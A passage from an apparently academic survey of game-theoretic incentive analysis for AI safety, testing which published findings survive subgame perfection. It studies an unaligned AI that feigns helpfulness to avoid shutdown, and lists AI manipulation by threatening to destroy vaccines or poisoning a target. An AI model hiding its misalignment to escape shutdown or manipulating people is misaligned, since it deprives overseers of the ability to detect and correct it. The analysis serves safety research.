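The pair might still prescribe poor play in a subgame that the players never reach. We can replace the play in each such subgame with whatever is jointly best there, starting with the smallest subgames. This leaves the expected reward unchanged, because the players never get there. In any subgame they do reach, their play must already be jointly best, since improving it would otherwise raise the expected reward. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium with the highest possible expected reward.

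Subgame perfection doesn't rule out any Nash equilibria in the assistance game itself, because no proper subgame separates the robot's decisions from the human's. The robot never observes the human's preferences, so its decisions rely on how she chose her earlier actions, and her decisions rely on its later ones.

At least one best pair is also trembling hand perfect. In each perturbed game, a pair with the highest reward among those that include the required mistakes is a Nash equilibrium. As the mistakes become rarer, such pairs approach a best pair for the original game.

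Worse equilibria may survive too. Suppose a human wants a red or a blue cup, each with probability one-half, and can press a left or a right button before the robot fetches one. Both get 1 if the cup is the right colour and 0 otherwise. They can always get 1 if each button stands for a colour. But in another equilibrium, which survives both refinements, she presses the left button whichever cup she wants, and the robot fetches the red one whichever button she presses. They then get 1/2 on average. She can't do better by pressing a different button, because the robot ignores both, and the robot can't do better by responding to the buttons, because her press doesn't depend on the colour she wants.

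The robot has no incentive to respond to the human in that equilibrium. The graphical test shows only that a response incentive exists for some set of probabilities, and here the human's own rule sets the probabilities. So in the assistance game, the finding that the robot responds to what she wants holds in the best equilibria but not in all.

### Deterring an attack

Vonk and colleagues give an example in which many equilibria lead to the same result. A country is militarily strong or weak with equal probability, and sends an adversary an explicit or a vague warning. The adversary sees both the country's strength and the warning, then attacks or holds back. The country gets 1 if it is not attacked, 0 if it is attacked while strong, and −1 if it is attacked while weak. The adversary gets −1,000 for attacking a strong country and 1 for attacking a weak one.

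The paper reports that the game has eight Nash equilibria and describes one that is subgame perfect. In that equilibrium, the country sends an explicit warning if it is strong and a vague one if it is weak, and the adversary attacks only if the country is weak, whatever the warning.

We can find all eight as long as holding back is worth more than −1,000 and less than 1 to the adversary. The adversary then does better to attack a weak country and to spare a strong one. The warning affects neither side's payoff directly, so the country can use any of four rules for choosing it. For each of these rules, Nash equilibrium leaves only one part of the adversary's plan open:

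- If a weak country sent the other warning, the adversary would have to attack. Otherwise the country would switch to that warning to avoid an attack.
- If a strong country sent the other warning, the adversary could plan either to attack or to hold back. The country is already safe and can't gain by switching.

This gives four rules with two plans each, or eight equilibria. In four of them, the adversary plans to attack a strong country that sends the unexpected warning, even though the adversary would lose 1,000 by doing so. The other four are subgame perfect. In all eight, the adversary ends up attacking if and only if the country is weak, so this finding survives subgame perfection.

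Removing the empty threats still matters for predicting the effect of an intervention. Vonk and colleagues consider an intervention in which allies force the country to send an explicit warning after everyone has chosen their policies. In the equilibrium they describe, the country's average payoff is 1 when it chooses to send an explicit warning but 0 when allies force it to, because the warning doesn't protect a weak country.

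A forced explicit warning also gives 0 in every other subgame perfect equilibrium. But in two of the Nash equilibria, a strong country normally sends a vague warning, and the adversary plans to attack if the warning is explicit. By forcing an explicit warning, the allies would trigger that attack, and the country would get −1/2 on average. Without an intervention, these equilibria look the same as the others.

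### An AI that hides whether it is aligned

The main example in Ward and colleagues is a shutdown game. An AI is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences ($V = 1$) or not ($V = -1$), and only the AI knows which. It helps humans ($D^S = 1$) or doesn't ($D^S = -1$). The human sees what it does and either leaves it running ($D^T = 1$) or shuts it down ($D^T = -1$). Their payoffs are

$$U^S = V D^S + 10\,D^T \qquad\qquad U^T = V D^T$$

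An aligned AI likes to help and an unaligned one doesn't, but both care much more about staying on. The human wants to shut down the AI only if it is unaligned.

In the equilibrium under study, the AI always helps, and the human shuts it down only if it doesn't. An unaligned AI gets 9 by helping and would get −9 by refusing. Since the AI helps whatever its type, the human can't learn its type from its behaviour, and she gets 0 on average. She would get 1 if she could see its type.

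Ward and colleagues decide whether this is deception by comparing the game with a modified version in which the human sees $V$. The AI has an incentive to signal its type if it has an incentive to influence her decision in the original game, but not in any Nash equilibrium of the modified game. It has an incentive to deceive her if, in addition, she would have acted differently had she seen $V$. Both conditions hold here, because a human who sees the AI's type leaves it running if it is aligned and shuts it down otherwise, regardless of what the AI does.

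Subgame perfection rules out none of the Nash equilibria in the original game. The human sees the AI's action but not its type, so the two decisions rely on each other, as in the job market game, and no proper subgame contains either of them.

The game has a second equilibrium in pure rules, in which the AI never helps and the human would shut it down if it did. This equilibrium requires the human to believe that an AI that unexpectedly helped would be at least as likely to be unaligned as aligned. Forward induction counts against that belief, because an unaligned AI gets 11 in this equilibrium and could get at most 9 by helping, while an aligned AI could raise its payoff from 9 to 11. By the published definitions, the AI has an incentive to deceive the human in both equilibria, so the finding doesn't depend on which equilibrium they play.

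The comparison game does have a proper subgame, since the human's decision no longer relies on the AI's decision rule. It also has a Nash equilibrium with a non-credible threat, in which an aligned AI doesn't help because the human would shut it down if it did. Subgame perfection removes this equilibrium, but the incentive finding stays the same because the human's action matches the AI's type in every equilibrium.

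In other games, refinement could change whether an analyst finds a signalling incentive. A signalling incentive requires that no equilibrium of the comparison game contains an incentive to influence the target. If the only equilibrium containing such an incentive depends on a non-credible threat, refinement removes it, and the analyst would find a signalling incentive after refinement but not before.

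Ward and colleagues also prove some general results that hold at every Nash equilibrium, and therefore at every subgame perfect one. For example, no player has an incentive to signal a variable that the target observes at every decision. In two-player games, an agent with an incentive to signal also has an incentive to deceive exactly when its policy isn't truthful, meaning the policy sometimes fails to make the target act as if they had seen the truth.

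### When the diagram itself is wrong

Other findings fail for reasons unrelated to threats. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examine a proposal for safer recommender systems. A system rewarded for clicks might push users towards extreme opinions because that makes their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Their diagram has no path from the recommendation through the user's later opinions to the reward, so they concluded that the system has no incentive to change those opinions.

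Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the model was built. If engineers train it on past clicks, it reflects how users changed after seeing earlier recommendations. If users reacted differently, its predictions would change, and so would the system's best policy. The system therefore adapts to how it influences people, even though the diagram has no path through their opinions. A model built another way might not have this problem, but its diagram would look the same.

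They conclude that an analyst can trust the incentives in a diagram only if the probability and payoff tables don't depend on one another or on the players' rules. Refinement can't help here because the recommender is the only decision-maker, so there are no threats to rule out, and the mistake is in the assumptions behind the payoff table.

A diagram can also mislead by leaving out a decision-maker. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward from each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose what to do. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the system appears not to be trying to influence the world, because the critic is only trying to predict accurately. Kenton and colleagues draw the actor as a second agent, and note that an analyst would then need a definition of incentives that covers what the two do jointly. If the modeller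 instead combines them into a single agent, the one-agent test finds the incentive to influence the world.

To avoid such mistakes, they propose finding the agents by experiment. A system counts as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different consequences. Their proof that the method draws the right diagram assumes subgame perfection, and a human who bluffs would violate this assumption. If experimenters changed the value of manipulated feedback from −1 to 1 and she still planned to refuse slanted forms, the experimenters might conclude that this plan doesn't depend on what the feedback is worth to her.

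The assumption is also demanding for a trained AI. Kenton and colleagues note that most trained reinforcement learning policies don't adapt to new consequences unless someone retrains them, so only the policy together with its training process counts as an agent. Subgame perfection may require the policy to choose well in situations it never encountered in training.

### People who give feedback strategically

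The 2025 work on strategic feedback mentioned earlier avoids empty threats by using other solution concepts. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for strategyproof training methods, which make honest reporting a dominant strategy for each labeller, meaning it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others report. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it survives trembles because honesty remains a best choice when others make mistakes.

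Their finding that a single strategic labeller can badly distort existing methods also doesn't rely on a threat, because the labeller submits false reports and the method processes them. But this assumes the developer has fixed the method in advance. If the developer could change it after seeing the reports, labellers would have to predict that change, and the developer's promise not to use their reports against them might not be credible.

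The predictions of the Stackelberg model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* are subgame perfect as long as the user's commitment is binding. If she could break it, the predictions might fail in the same way as the human's bluff.

### Which findings hold up?

| Finding | Solution concept or assumption | Does it survive subgame perfection? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
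| A human can deter manipulation by planning to refuse feedback | Some Nash equilibria | No, if manipulated feedback is worth more than 0 to her | Commitment, repetition or a real preference for refusing |
| An AI manipulates by threatening to destroy vaccines (Ward and colleagues) | Best response to a committed threat | Yes with commitment; without it, the threat is empty but may pass the test | Whether the AI can bind itself |
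| An AI manipulates by poisoning the target (Ward and colleagues) | Best available action | Yes | The cost of poisoning, and what the other AI does without feedback |
| A shared value prior removes the incentive to manipulate | Best policy for the manipulator | Yes | Whether people's values really are similar |
| A robot responds to what the human wants (Hammond and colleagues) | One decision, with earlier actions fixed | In the best equilibria, but not in all | Whether her actions reveal her preferences |
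| An adversary attacks only a weak country (Vonk and colleagues) | Nash equilibrium | Yes, since it holds in all eight | Whether the adversary can see the country's capabilities |
| An AI has an incentive to hide whether it is aligned (Ward and colleagues) | Nash equilibrium | Yes, because there is no proper subgame | Whether the human can see its type |
| A recommender has no incentive to change opinions | Best policy for a single agent | Refinement makes no difference | How engineers built the model of the user |
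| One labeller can distort a training method | Best response to a fixed method | Yes | Whether the developer has committed to the method |
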